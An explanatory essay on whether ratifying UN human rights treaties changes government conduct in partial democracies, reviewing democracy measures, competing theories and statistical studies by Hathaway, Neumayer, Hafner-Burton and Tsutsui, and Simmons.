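# Does treaty ratification change state conduct where courts, elections and the press are weak?

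## Ratification, compliance and partial democracy

Treaty ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding, usually after its representatives have signed it. For about 25 years, lawyers and political scientists have studied whether ratification changes what governments do. Most of their evidence concerns human rights treaties, where there is most reason to doubt that it does. A government that breaks a trade agreement hurts its trading partners, which can retaliate, but one that tortures prisoners mostly hurts people under its own rule, and the other parties to the treaty lose little. Hafner-Burton (2012) also points out in *International Regimes for Human Rights* that there is no global police force or criminal justice system for human rights. Some regions have human rights courts, but much of the pressure on a government to keep its word has to come from its own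 judges, legislators, voters and journalists. The hard cases are the many states where these people have only limited influence over the government.

### From signature to binding duty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. A state normally signs a treaty first. If the treaty requires ratification, a signatory does not yet have to carry out its terms. Article 18 requires only that it refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state then ratifies, for a large treaty usually by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General or another depositary. A state that never signed can accede instead. Accession has the same legal effect, and statistical studies generally count it as ratification.

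A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it, because most multilateral treaties start to bind only when a fixed number of states have ratified. This can take years. Governments concluded the Vienna Convention in May 1969, for example, and it entered into force in January 1980. A state that joins a treaty already in force is normally bound from the day it joins.

According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the legislation that the treaty needs. A careful government changes its law before it ratifies, so any improvement may show up in the data before the ratification date, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then miss it. Researchers still have good reasons to use the date. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, a book-length study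 of the main UN treaties, chooses ratification over vaguer ideas such as "norms" because it is a public and explicit promise that anyone can observe.

States can also ratify a treaty without accepting all of it, by entering a reservation that excludes or modifies some of its provisions for themselves. Saudi Arabia, for example, ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000 with a reservation that frees it from any term that conflicts with Islamic law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but largely leaves it to the other parties to object. A party that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation, and an objection does not by itself stop the treaty from taking effect between that party and the reserving state.

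In most fields, reciprocity discourages reservations, because if one state exempts itself from a duty towards another, the other no longer owes it that duty. Reciprocity does not discourage reservations to human rights treaties in the same way, because if another state exempts itself from a duty to protect women's rights, Sweden gains nothing from being allowed to treat Swedish women worse. Two states coded "1" for ratification in a dataset may therefore have made rather different promises.

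Whether domestic courts can enforce a ratified treaty depends on the country's constitution. In monist systems, judges can apply the treaty directly. Dutch courts must even set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. In dualist systems, the treaty binds the state towards other states, but litigants cannot rely on it directly in domestic courts until the legislature passes a statute giving it effect. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people could rely on it directly in British courts only from 2000, when the Human Rights Act came into force. The United States falls between the two systems. Its constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but when it ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, it declared that the main articles are not self-executing, meaning that courts cannot enforce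 them without further legislation.

Under international law, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify breaching a treaty. But internal law can determine whether a prisoner can bring a case at all. Direct application of a treaty gives a judge the authority to rule against the government, but it doesn't protect her from losing her job afterwards.

### Compliance and treaty effect

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches a treaty's rules, whatever the reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what the state did after ratifying and what it would have done otherwise. Suppose a country's police gave up torture decades ago and the country now ratifies a ban. It complies from the first day, even though the treaty has not changed its conduct.

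A treaty can also reduce abuses in a country that still violates it. Suppose a country's police torture 1,000 people a year when it ratifies. Five years later they torture 600, but without the treaty they would have tortured 900. The country is still in breach, but ratification has reduced the number of victims by 300 a year. Had the figure without the treaty been 500, ratification would have made things worse.

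The 900 (or the 500) never happened, so researchers have to estimate it from other states or other years. The estimate will be wrong if the governments that ratify already differed from those that do not. Simmons describes a long-standing disagreement over who should carry the burden of proof. One camp holds that states mostly obey international law and leaves it to sceptics to show otherwise. The other regards international law as inherently weak and wants firm causal evidence before crediting a treaty with any effect. High compliance figures cannot settle this, because compliance would also be high if every state had ratified only what it was already doing.

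### How researchers measure partial democracy

A partial democracy is a state, including one in transition, that has some political competition but lacks fully developed elections, courts or press freedom. No major dataset has a variable that matches this definition exactly, so studies use one of three existing measures and set their own cutoffs.

Polity is the oldest of the three and was for a long time the usual choice in treaty research. It grades each state from -10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) according to how the chief executive comes to power, what limits the executive's authority and how open political competition is. It has no component for press freedom. A common convention puts democracies at 6 and above, autocracies at -6 and below, and calls everything between them "anocracy". Hafner-Burton instead calls a score below 7 the standard definition of a non-democracy and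 tries a score below 1 as an alternative. The choice of cutoff makes little difference for her purpose, because 99% of non-democracies belonged to at least one of the main UN human rights treaties on the first definition and 98% on the second. The cutoff matters more when a study claims that treaties work in the middle of the scale and not at the ends.

The version of Polity that most statistical work uses also assigns a 0 to a state whose central authority has collapsed, so a country in civil war can be counted as a partial democracy.

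The V-Dem project at the University of Gothenburg relies on ratings by thousands of country experts. Its yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), sorts states into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections and has a satisfactory level of those freedoms. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

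The third measure comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. Each country gets 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, up to 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals, weighted equally, determine whether it is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The latest edition is *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026). Both sets of counts are for 2025.

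| Measure | Category | States |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (179 states and territories) | Liberal democracy | 31 |
| | Electoral democracy | 56 |
| | Electoral autocracy | 57 |
| | Closed autocracy | 35 |
| Freedom House (195 countries) | Free | 88 |
| | Partly Free | 48 |
| | Not Free | 59 |

Depending on the measure, partial democracies make up either a quarter of the world's states (the 48 that Freedom House rates Partly Free) or nearly two thirds (the 113 in V-Dem's two electoral categories). The larger number is certainly too large. V-Dem's electoral democracies include Canada and the United Kingdom, though few people would say their courts and elections only partly work. Its electoral autocracies include Tajikistan, where opposition parties have little room to compete and which Freedom House scores at 5 out of 100. The smaller number probably leaves some states out. Freedom House moved Malawi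 and Fiji up to Free in its latest edition, but V-Dem still places both so near the border with autocracy that it cannot be sure of the classification.

Of the 21 states that Nord and colleagues place in this "grey zone", 13 are just on the democratic side (including Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia) and 8 are just on the other (including Indonesia, Mexico and Zambia). The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95, with 87 as the best estimate. Labels can also differ for countries away from the border. Freedom House rates Hungary and India Partly Free, while V-Dem classes both as electoral autocracies. Two studies of "partial democracies" can report opposite findings simply because they looked at different countries.

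States also change regime type. Fewer than half of the countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005 still had that rating twenty years later. Nine had become Free and stayed Free, and nineteen had become Not Free. Nicaragua was one of the nineteen, and its Freedom House score fell by 49 points over the period. A state may ratify a treaty under one kind of regime and break it under another, and a study that classifies states only once, at ratification, will then attribute the breach to the wrong kind of regime.

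### Weak in different places

A single score also doesn't show which institution is weak. El Salvador is the clearest recent case of a country with real elections but courts under the president's control. During President Nayib Bukele's first years in office, the Supreme Court often ruled against him, and he often defied it. In 2021 voters gave him a larger majority in the legislature, and he used it to replace the attorney general and every member of the court's constitutional chamber. The new judges soon set aside the ban on presidential re-election, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

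In Senegal, by contrast, an independent court, civil society groups and young people pushed back when a president tried to postpone elections and exclude his opponents. Freedom House rated the country Free again in 2024.

A country can also have capable courts and a restricted press. Singapore's courts are able, and foreign companies willingly bring commercial disputes to them, but its press works under government licence. Critics of the government doubt that the judges are as independent in political cases. In many places, elections have continued while other checks on government have weakened. In the United States, according to Nord and colleagues, V-Dem's measure of the legislature's constraints on the executive fell by about a third in 2025, while the electoral measures held steady. Worldwide, the number of liberal democracies has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31, while the number of electoral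 democracies has risen from 46 to 56.

For treaties, these differences matter more than the total score. A torture victim in one state may find a judge who will hear the case, while a victim in another state with the same Polity score may find a newspaper that will report it or an opposition party that wants to use it at the next election. Courts, legislatures, elections, the press and citizen groups together make up domestic oversight, the means by which people inside a country can expose or punish their government's treaty breaches.

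### The treaties and the scores

Four UN treaties carry most of the research.

- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, 1966) protects fair trial, free expression, assembly, voting and freedom from arbitrary arrest, and a separate optional protocol lets individuals complain to a UN committee.
- The Convention against Torture (1984) bans torture without exception, even in wartime, and obliges parties to make it a crime.
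- The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW, 1979) covers law, politics, education, work and the family.
- The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) sets standards of protection, health and schooling for people under 18, and every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

To test whether ratification changes how states behave, researchers need to score each country's conduct each year, and for physical abuse they have mostly used three measures. The CIRI dataset, created by the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards, scores each country 0, 1 or 2 on torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. The four scores are added to form an index from 0 to 8, where 8 is best. The Political Terror Scale gives each country a single grade from 1, for a secure rule of law where torture is rare, to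 5, for terror that reaches the whole population. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway built a scale for torture alone, from 1 for no allegations to 5 for widespread torture. Because CIRI runs in the opposite direction from the other two, a positive coefficient on ratification indicates better conduct in studies that use CIRI and worse conduct in studies that use either of the others.

All these scales are coarse. The invented country that went from 1,000 victims a year to 600 might well keep the same grade throughout, and a study would then find no effect. The scales also share sources. Coders assign grades based on the US State Department's annual human rights reports and, for CIRI and the Political Terror Scale, Amnesty International's as well. Researchers disagree about whether these reports have held all countries and decades to the same standard. Freedom House notes that the US government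 has substantially revised its newest reports and dropped several sections, including the one on political participation. That section was not about torture, but coders can no longer assume that the template stays the same from year to year.

V-Dem's experts rate freedom from torture directly rather than coding a fixed set of reports, and they found substantial declines in 33 countries between 2015 and 2025. This rating is also part of V-Dem's liberal democracy index, so a study that uses the index to test whether the torture convention works better in more liberal states is already grouping states partly by how much they torture. The Polity index does not include torture.

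## How a ratified treaty could change a government's conduct

Researchers cannot tell from a better score in the years after ratification why a government's conduct changed. To connect the change to the treaty, they need to explain who would hold the government to its promise, since other states have little reason to enforce it.

### Mobilisation at home

In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons (2012) argues that the people a treaty protects will get their own government to change its conduct, since they have the most at stake. She accepts that other governments will not force it to change.

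Ratification can put an issue the government would otherwise have left alone on the national agenda. It can also give litigants a legal claim, at least where courts apply treaties. And it raises people's expectation that a demand will succeed, because the government has already publicly accepted the principle. Ministers can still argue about what the text requires. But as Simmons points out, once they have committed to the opposite, they will find it harder to claim that torture is nobody else's business, or that a tight budget justifies schooling boys before girls.

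Changing the agenda requires a legislature with some independence, a lawsuit requires a judge who will hear it, and a campaign requires some freedom to meet and publish. In El Salvador, where the president's allies control both the legislature and the constitutional court, campaigners would have to rely mostly on public pressure.

Simmons expects the effect of ratification to depend on the type of regime. People in a stable democracy are free to press their demands, but they have little motive to organise because they already have most of the rights in question, especially the political ones. People in a stable autocracy have strong reasons to organise but almost no chance to do so. Her example is Tiananmen Square, where the Chinese army crushed mass protests in 1989. She therefore expects the largest effect in regimes between these two, especially in countries in transition, where nobody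 yet knows which institutions will last.

The argument is that people mobilise when the chance of success times the gain is greater than the cost. In the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, mobilising costs 1 everywhere and the treaty doubles the chance of success everywhere.

| State | Gain | Chance without treaty | Chance with treaty | Expected value without | Expected value with |
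|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Partial democracy | 6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Democracy | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected value exceeds the cost of 1 only in the partial democracy, so the treaty sets off a campaign only there, and even that campaign fails seven times in ten. A study that averages over many such countries would therefore find a much smaller improvement than the successful campaigns achieve.

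The peak in the middle depends on the numbers chosen. If people in the democracy stood to gain 2 instead of 1, the expected value would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 and they would mobilise too. This is plausible when an established democracy lags on one right, and one of the four country studies in Simmons's book is about women's rights in Japan. In the autocracy, the gain would have to exceed 25 to make a campaign worthwhile, and it would have to be larger still if protesters risked prison.

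Partial democracies may also respond differently from one another. If the chance of success had started at 0.05, the treaty would have raised the expected value only from 0.3 to 0.6, and people still would not have mobilised. If it had started at 0.20, people would have mobilised without the treaty, which would only have improved their odds.

A country can also be in the middle of the scale without being in transition. Singapore has combined able courts with a licensed press for decades. A study may well code it as an intermediate regime, but very little there is open to change, so Simmons's argument gives much less reason to expect a treaty to matter.

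### Promises without penalties

Enforcement theorists doubt that a promise changes much unless someone punishes those who break it. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) is the best-known statement of this view. It responds to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement is unimportant.

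High compliance with a treaty may simply mean that states promised little. States choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding do any harm. She finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes at concerts as those in a better-funded one, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without checking whether her orchestras switched to easier pieces.

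Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is how much the treaty would change states' conduct if they fully complied.

To show why deeper agreements need stronger punishments, they model two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Deeper cuts benefit both states, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Each state can deter the other from cheating on a 5 percent cut by threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods. The strongest such threat, to suspend cooperation permanently, can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent.

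Downs and colleagues' historical cases fit their model, though they picked them as counterexamples and do not present them as typical. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Under the early rules on oil pollution at sea, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required ships to carry special ballast tanks and let ports detain those without a certificate. Detention cost the owner around $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices, new ideas and domestic transitions have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

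Their theory covers treaties on trade, arms and pollution. Extended to human rights, where other states seldom retaliate, it predicts that ratifying a ban on torture will change nothing in either a country that gave up torture long ago or one whose police rely on it. The ban is a shallow promise for the first country, which goes on complying, and a very deep one for the second, which goes on torturing.

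This forecast assumes that punishment has to come from abroad, but Downs and colleagues also count domestic law, as in the European Union, among the possible means of enforcement. Judges, voters or protesters who can punish a breach can enforce a treaty as a trading partner enforces a tariff agreement. Mobilisation theory is then partly an account of where the penalty comes from, and the main disagreement is over whether people in a partial democracy can make it large enough to deter a breach.

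### Breach without bad faith

Downs and colleagues criticise the managerial school, whose case Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out in *On Compliance*. In their view, governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Officials save effort by following an established rule instead of weighing its disadvantages again each time, they helped negotiate terms their country could accept, and they feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this is a working assumption. They think nobody can verify how far states comply in general, and that the realist view, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is equally untestable.

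They trace most breaches to vague treaty language, a lack of means, or the time that large changes take. They argue that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but that to cut sulphur dioxide emissions a government must control power stations and motorists, which takes legislation, technical staff and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported, as required, how much of the damaging chemicals they consumed. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

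A ban on torture, as in the nuclear case, only requires the government to stop doing something. But a minister who sincerely wants to stop torture still has to supervise every police station in the country, and in that respect the ban is closer to the sulphur case.

Chayes and Chayes describe human rights treaties as an extreme case of delay between promise and performance, and argue that their drafters meant them to start a process that might take a long time. This implies that a partial democracy would improve gradually, and faster where its administration is competent. A study covering only the first few years after ratification could easily miss that improvement, but a theory with no time limit is also hard to refute. Chayes and Chayes also admit that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them. Clearer rules and technical assistance will not help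 much when the government itself orders torture.

### Fitting in with other states

In *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) distinguish three ways of influencing a government. Coercion changes its incentives, and persuasion changes what its officials believe. In what they call acculturation, a government adopts the habits of the states around it because it feels social pressure from them and wants to belong, whether or not anyone has convinced it. They argue that legal scholars have built their models on coercion and persuasion, even though both face structural obstacles in human rights law. Their later book, *Socializing States*, keeps the three categories but calls the first material inducement instead of coercion, and gives mimicry as an example of acculturation.

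Governments most easily mimic what outsiders can see. A government can pass a law against torture or open a human rights commission within a year while its police behave as before. If acculturation is the main force, laws and offices should change well before conduct does, and the pace should depend more on a state's ties to other states than on its own courts. Acculturation should work no differently in partial democracies. They may still differ later, because once a government has copied a law for appearances, a lawyer can try to use it before a reasonably independent judge.

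### What a treaty adds to a constitution

Many partial democracies already have constitutions that forbid torture and guarantee free speech. If those clauses have not restrained the government, it is unclear why the same words in a treaty would. Two law professors, Edward Swaine and Joel Trachtman, put this objection to Simmons. Swaine argues that domestic rules, like treaties, can change the agenda, support lawsuits and rally campaigners. Trachtman argues that a state intending to improve rights doesn't need the treaty, and that any other state will ignore it.

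Simmons replies that repetition makes a legal system stronger. Common-law lawyers would rather have many precedents than one. The UN treaties themselves overlap, since the ICCPR, CEDAW and the convention on racial discrimination all include a right to vote. When a norm exists at both levels, more people watch the government and there is more than one place to challenge it.

She also argues that treaties can work through constitutions. With Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, she measured how closely national constitutions in force in 1965, and those written after the ICCPR appeared, matched the rights in the covenant. Countries that ratified later wrote constitutions much closer to the covenant than their old ones, and the shift was larger than in countries that did not ratify. Ratification was associated with better protection of rights, both directly and through the constitutional clauses,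 and so were the clauses themselves. This is suggestive, but the same reformers may have wanted both the covenant and the new constitution, in which case neither need have caused the other.

Trachtman's dilemma is also weakest for partial democracies, because it assumes that the state has a single intention. In such a country, the president may want to avoid legal limits, while some judges, some legislators and perhaps the next government may want to enforce them. A ratified treaty gives them a legal text to cite besides the constitution, and although a president with a friendly majority can often rewrite the constitution, he can't rewrite the ICCPR on his own. The treaty helps less if judges he appointed also hear the treaty claims. The victim then needs a forum outside the country, such as the UN committee that hears complaints under the ICCPR's optional protocol.

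Swaine adds, and Simmons does not dispute, that a new treaty may prompt reforms even in states that never ratify it. Simmons also grants that agreements without legal force can raise expectations, as the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 did in Eastern Europe. Both points leave less of any change in conduct for ratification itself to explain. If a treaty also improves conduct in states that do not ratify it, statistical comparisons between them and ratifiers will understate the treaty's effect.

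### When pressure backfires

Mobilisation helps only if the government gives way, and it may crack down instead. The political scientists Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter have modelled this interaction formally. Simmons discusses critics such as Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri, who argue that zealous prosecutions in countries with unstable institutions make peace and justice less likely. Those are largely the countries where she expects treaties to do the most good. She replies that such critics worry about courts having too much power, while she is studying the political effect of a commitment. That seems to me only a partial answer, because lawsuits are one of the ways she says treaties can change conduct.

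James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff suggest that repressive governments ratify the torture convention to show opponents they will torture even if doing so has worse consequences for them. Simmons objects that nearly all governments deny torturing anyone, which would defeat the purpose.

### The rival predictions

A simpler expectation is that treaties work better in more democratic states. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, reviewed earlier work linking compliance to the type of domestic regime. If courts and voters enforce treaties, the effect of a treaty should be larger where courts and voters are stronger. But compliance can rise with democracy while the treaty effect falls, because the most democratic states often have the least left to change. Chayes and Chayes even doubt that democracies are more law-abiding, and cite a 1972 US appeals court ruling that Congress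 may denounce treaties if it sees fit.

The managerial theory ties a treaty's effect to a state's administrative means, and the socialisation theory ties it to the state's foreign connections, so neither fits neatly into a ranking by regime. The other theories differ most in their predictions for partial democracies.

| Effect of ratification | Reasoning | Expected in partial democracies |
|---|---|---|
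| Rises with democracy | Stronger courts and voters enforce the treaty better | Some improvement, less than in full democracies |
| Peaks in the middle | Simmons: only there do people have both motive and means to mobilise | The largest improvement |
| None | Downs and colleagues, extended to human rights: states promise little or face no penalty | No change, unless people at home can impose a penalty |
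| Harmful | Snyder and Vinjamuri, extended from prosecutions to treaties: legal pressure destabilises weak institutions | Worse conduct, especially during transitions |

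## What comparisons across countries found

Researchers have tested these predictions by comparing most of the world's countries over several decades. For each country in each year, they record how badly the government behaved and whether it had ratified. Then they compare ratifiers with other states of similar wealth, population and political system. Simmons lists Linda Camp Keith's 1999 article on the ICCPR among the first such studies. Neumayer's *Do international human rights treaties improve respect for human rights?* (2005) recounts Keith's finding that parties to the covenant often had better records than non-parties. But when she compared each party's two years before ratification with the period after it, she found no significant change.

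### Worse scores after ratification

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, used far more data and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. She studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Ratifiers generally had better ratings in her data too, but whatever gives a country a good record may also lead it to ratify. She therefore controlled for each country's score in the previous year and for factors including war, population, income, democracy and dependence on aid. For most of the treaties she used ordered probit, a method for ranked grades that may not be evenly spaced. She also counted the years since ratification, because she expected any effect to build up slowly.

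With these controls in place, countries that had ratified often behaved worse than she would otherwise have expected. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several seemed to be associated with worse ones. In full democracies, however, ratification did appear to be associated with better practices.

Hathaway explains this by pointing out that ratifying a treaty also declares a position. If other governments reward the declaration and hardly anyone checks what follows, a repressive government can ratify to relieve the pressure for real change. The ratification rates fit this account. Among countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, the rate for the torture convention was 49% where torture was rarest and 51% where it was worst. For Article 21, an optional clause that lets other parties file complaints against a state, the rate was 42% where torture was rarest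 and 2% where it was worst.

She does not claim to have shown that treaties cause abuse, although she thinks it would be premature to rule it out. Governments with worse records may be more eager to ratify, and ratification may expose more of their abuses. Neumayer also objects that her ordered probit model gave each country its own baseline, which is known to bias the estimates.

Hathaway's exception is also hard to apply to partial democracies. She defines a full democracy as a country with the top score of 10. Comparing full democracies with all other countries puts partial democracies in the same group as dictatorships, so an improvement in partial democracies could cancel out a deterioration in dictatorships.

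Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result for government repression between 1976 and 1999. They studied six UN treaties and found that the longer a state had been a party to the ICCPR or the torture convention, the worse its record was. They argue that governments often ratify as window dressing, but that the worldwide standing of human rights still helps activists. In their data, countries whose citizens took part in more international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had better records.

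Neumayer points out that the harmful treaty effect seems to lose statistical significance once the model gives each year its own baseline to account for worldwide trends. If reported abuse rose worldwide as treaties aged, the two would look connected even if neither influenced the other. He also questions counting years since ratification, because this assumes that the tenth year adds as much to the effect as the first. These objections weaken the case that ratification does harm, but they aren't evidence that it helps.

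### Effects that grow with democracy

Neumayer allowed the effect of ratification to vary with how democratic a country was. For political imprisonment, torture and killings, he used the Political Terror Scale, coded from Amnesty International's reports, for 1980 to 2001. For civil liberties, he used Freedom House's rating from 1 to 7, which goes back to 1972. Higher numbers are worse on both scales. His main method compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as culture, cannot distort the result.

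To let the effect vary, he used an interaction term, which is simply two variables multiplied together. In its plainest form, such a model looks like this:

abuse = a + b × ratified + c × democracy + d × (ratified × democracy)

"Ratified" is 1 for a state that has ratified and 0 for one that has not, so the effect of ratifying is b + d × democracy. Each extra point of democracy changes that effect by d. Without the d × democracy term, the effect would have to be b in every country. If d is negative, ratification reduces abuse more (or increases it less) in more democratic states.

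Neumayer shifted the Polity scale to run from 0 to 20. He estimated b at 0.198 and d at -0.016 for the torture convention, and b at 0.260 and d at -0.017 for the ICCPR. The table applies these estimates to five points on the usual Polity scale, for an imaginary country whose citizens belong to no international NGOs. Positive numbers mean more abuse after ratification.

| Polity score | Effect of the torture convention | Effect of the ICCPR |
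|---|---|---|
| -10 | +0.20 | +0.26 |
| -5 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| 0 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| 5 | -0.04 | +0.01 |
| 10 | -0.12 | -0.08 |

The estimated effect of ratification crosses zero at a Polity score of about 2 for the torture convention and about 5 for the ICCPR. Most researchers would class states with these scores as partial democracies, so on these estimates ratification does little to improve or worsen their conduct.

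Even in a full democracy the improvement is small, at 0.12 on a five-grade scale, which is equivalent to one country in eight moving up one grade. The effect builds over time to about 1.4 times that size, because the model includes the previous year's score. The slopes for both treaties are statistically significant, which means that the effect changes with democracy. This does not establish that the effect differs from zero at any particular level of democracy.

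Neumayer found that ratifying the torture convention helped more in countries where more international NGOs had members, relative to population, just as it helped more in more democratic countries. For a partial democracy with many such links, the figures in the table would be lower, meaning less abuse. This finding is less robust than the one about democracy. It disappeared when he switched to ordered probit, and the NGO effects were much weaker when he used scores based on State Department reports instead of Amnesty's. The count also includes organisations that have nothing to do with human rights, because he had no comprehensive data on those that do.

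Some treaties did not follow this pattern. Ratifying the Inter-American torture convention was associated with less abuse in the least democratic countries, and this benefit shrank as democracy rose. Neumayer calls these results counterintuitive and leaves them to future research. He found no detectable effect of the ICCPR on civil liberties when he compared each country with itself over time. Ratifying the ICCPR's optional protocol was associated with better civil liberties, mostly in less democratic states, but few such states had ratified it, and the difference by level of democracy disappeared in an ordered probit model.

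Neumayer also found that abuses rose during officially declared emergencies, when the ICCPR lets a party suspend some of its obligations. He takes this as indirect evidence that ratification matters, since a government that ignored the treaty would have no reason to file notice of an emergency. That is plausible, but real emergencies tend to bring abuses whether or not a government files notice.

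### Governments that already abuse

If treaties work mainly in democracies, they may do nothing for the people in most danger. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, examined this using the same kind of five-grade scale and data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003. They first repeated, for all states, the test of whether ratification's effect depends on democracy. For the ICCPR, they found the same pattern as Neumayer. By their coefficients, ratification cut the odds of a worse grade by more than half at a Polity score of 10, roughly doubled them at -10 and left them almost unchanged at 0. For the torture convention, the effect barely varied with democracy, whereas Neumayer had found the pattern there too.

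Next they kept only the states that scored 3 or worse at ratification. They call these states repressors and often write of the world's worst abusers, but the group is much wider. By their count, 81 of the 168 governments in Amnesty's data for 2003 were repressive, and a fifth of the states in the repressive sample had democratic systems. The sample must also include many partial democracies.

In this group neither treaty had a detectable effect one year after ratification. Other scholars had argued that human rights treaties need much longer to work. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui doubted that more time would help, but they tested the idea by rerunning the model for each yearly gap between ratification and outcome, up to fifteen years, which would also detect intermittent reform. They still found no detectable effect. A state in the worst grade when it ratified had a predicted chance of about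 50% of moving to any better grade, about the same as a worst-grade state that ratified neither treaty. The optional protocol made no measurable difference either.

They concede that the treaties may have kept some governments from getting even worse. This would be impossible to see among governments already in the worst grade, because the scale has no lower one.

Their claim that democracy doesn't make the treaties work in repressive states is less secure. Among all states, each Polity point improved the ICCPR's effect by 0.073. Among repressive states, the figure fell to 0.046 and was no longer statistically significant. But the sample had also shrunk from 3,345 observations to 1,998, which makes any estimate less certain. The 95% confidence interval for repressive states runs from a benefit of 0.103 per Polity point to a harm of 0.011, a range that includes both zero and the 0.073 found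 for all states. We therefore can't tell from these data whether democracy makes the ICCPR more useful in repressive states.

### A peak that a straight line cannot show

None of these models could have confirmed Simmons's prediction that ratification matters most for states in the middle of the range. With a simple interaction term, the estimated effect can only follow a straight line, so its highest and lowest points are always at the ends. If the true effect peaks in the middle, the estimates will miss that peak and may suggest that ratification matters most for the wrong group of states.

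Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of autocracies scored -10, partial democracies scored 0 and full democracies scored 10. Ratification doesn't change abuse in the autocracies, but lowers it by 0.30 in the partial democracies and by 0.15 in the full democracies. The right-hand column gives the straight line that best fits these invented numbers.

| Regime | True effect | Effect on the fitted line |
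|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 0 | -0.075 |
| Partial democracy | -0.30 | -0.150 |
| Full democracy | -0.15 | -0.225 |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that treaties work best in full democracies. She would underestimate the true effect in partial democracies by half and find an improvement in autocracies where there was none. If the true effect in full democracies were also zero, the line would be flat at -0.10, and democracy would seem not to matter.

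The researcher can avoid this by estimating the effect separately for each group of states, or by adding a squared term so that the fitted line can curve. Each group contains fewer observations than the full sample, so the separate estimates are less precise, and the researcher has to decide where one group ends and the next begins.

Simmons groups countries by their history, while Neumayer's model uses each country's score in each year. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, her middle group consists of countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, which she describes as a very large and mixed set. Her article *Civil Rights in International Law* defines transitional countries as those with "some fleeting experience with democratic governance".

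This makes it easier for Neumayer and Simmons to read similar data differently. Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988, in the last years of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, and scored near the top of the Polity scale from 1990, so nearly all its years as a party are democratic ones. In Neumayer's model, a fall in torture over that period counts as evidence that the convention works better in more democratic states. Simmons can count the same fall as evidence that it works in the middle group, because a country that has been both a dictatorship and a democracy is not a stable case of either. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui describe their result for all states as consistent with both Neumayer and Simmons, but fitting a straight line cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

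Simmons's middle group also differs from the states that V-Dem or Freedom House would classify as partial democracies today. It can include states whose courts and elections work well now but did not always. Her results are therefore about countries with an unsettled political past, and they apply to states with weak courts or a restricted press only to the extent that the two groups overlap.

### What improved in the middle group

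Simmons tested ten outcomes. For the ICCPR, she looked at fair trials, religious freedom and the death penalty, and for the torture convention, she looked only at torture. For women's rights, she used the ratio of girls to boys in primary school, women's share of public employment, and access to modern contraception and other reproductive health care. For children, she used child labour, child soldiers and immunisation.

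Simmons reports that ratification led to better practices on average in all four fields by several measures, and that the improvements were concentrated in the middle group. The ICCPR did not lead stable autocracies to protect civil liberties. She found many of the same patterns, though weaker, for regional torture treaties.

The outcomes Simmons studies depend much less on reports of hidden abuse, such as torture concealed by police, than those in Hathaway's and Neumayer's studies. Her outcomes include vaccinations, which health ministries count. But anyone who tests ten outcomes in several groups of states will get a few significant results by chance. Simmons accepts that no single indicator or estimate settles the matter and rests her case on the overall pattern, which she calls "pretty compelling".

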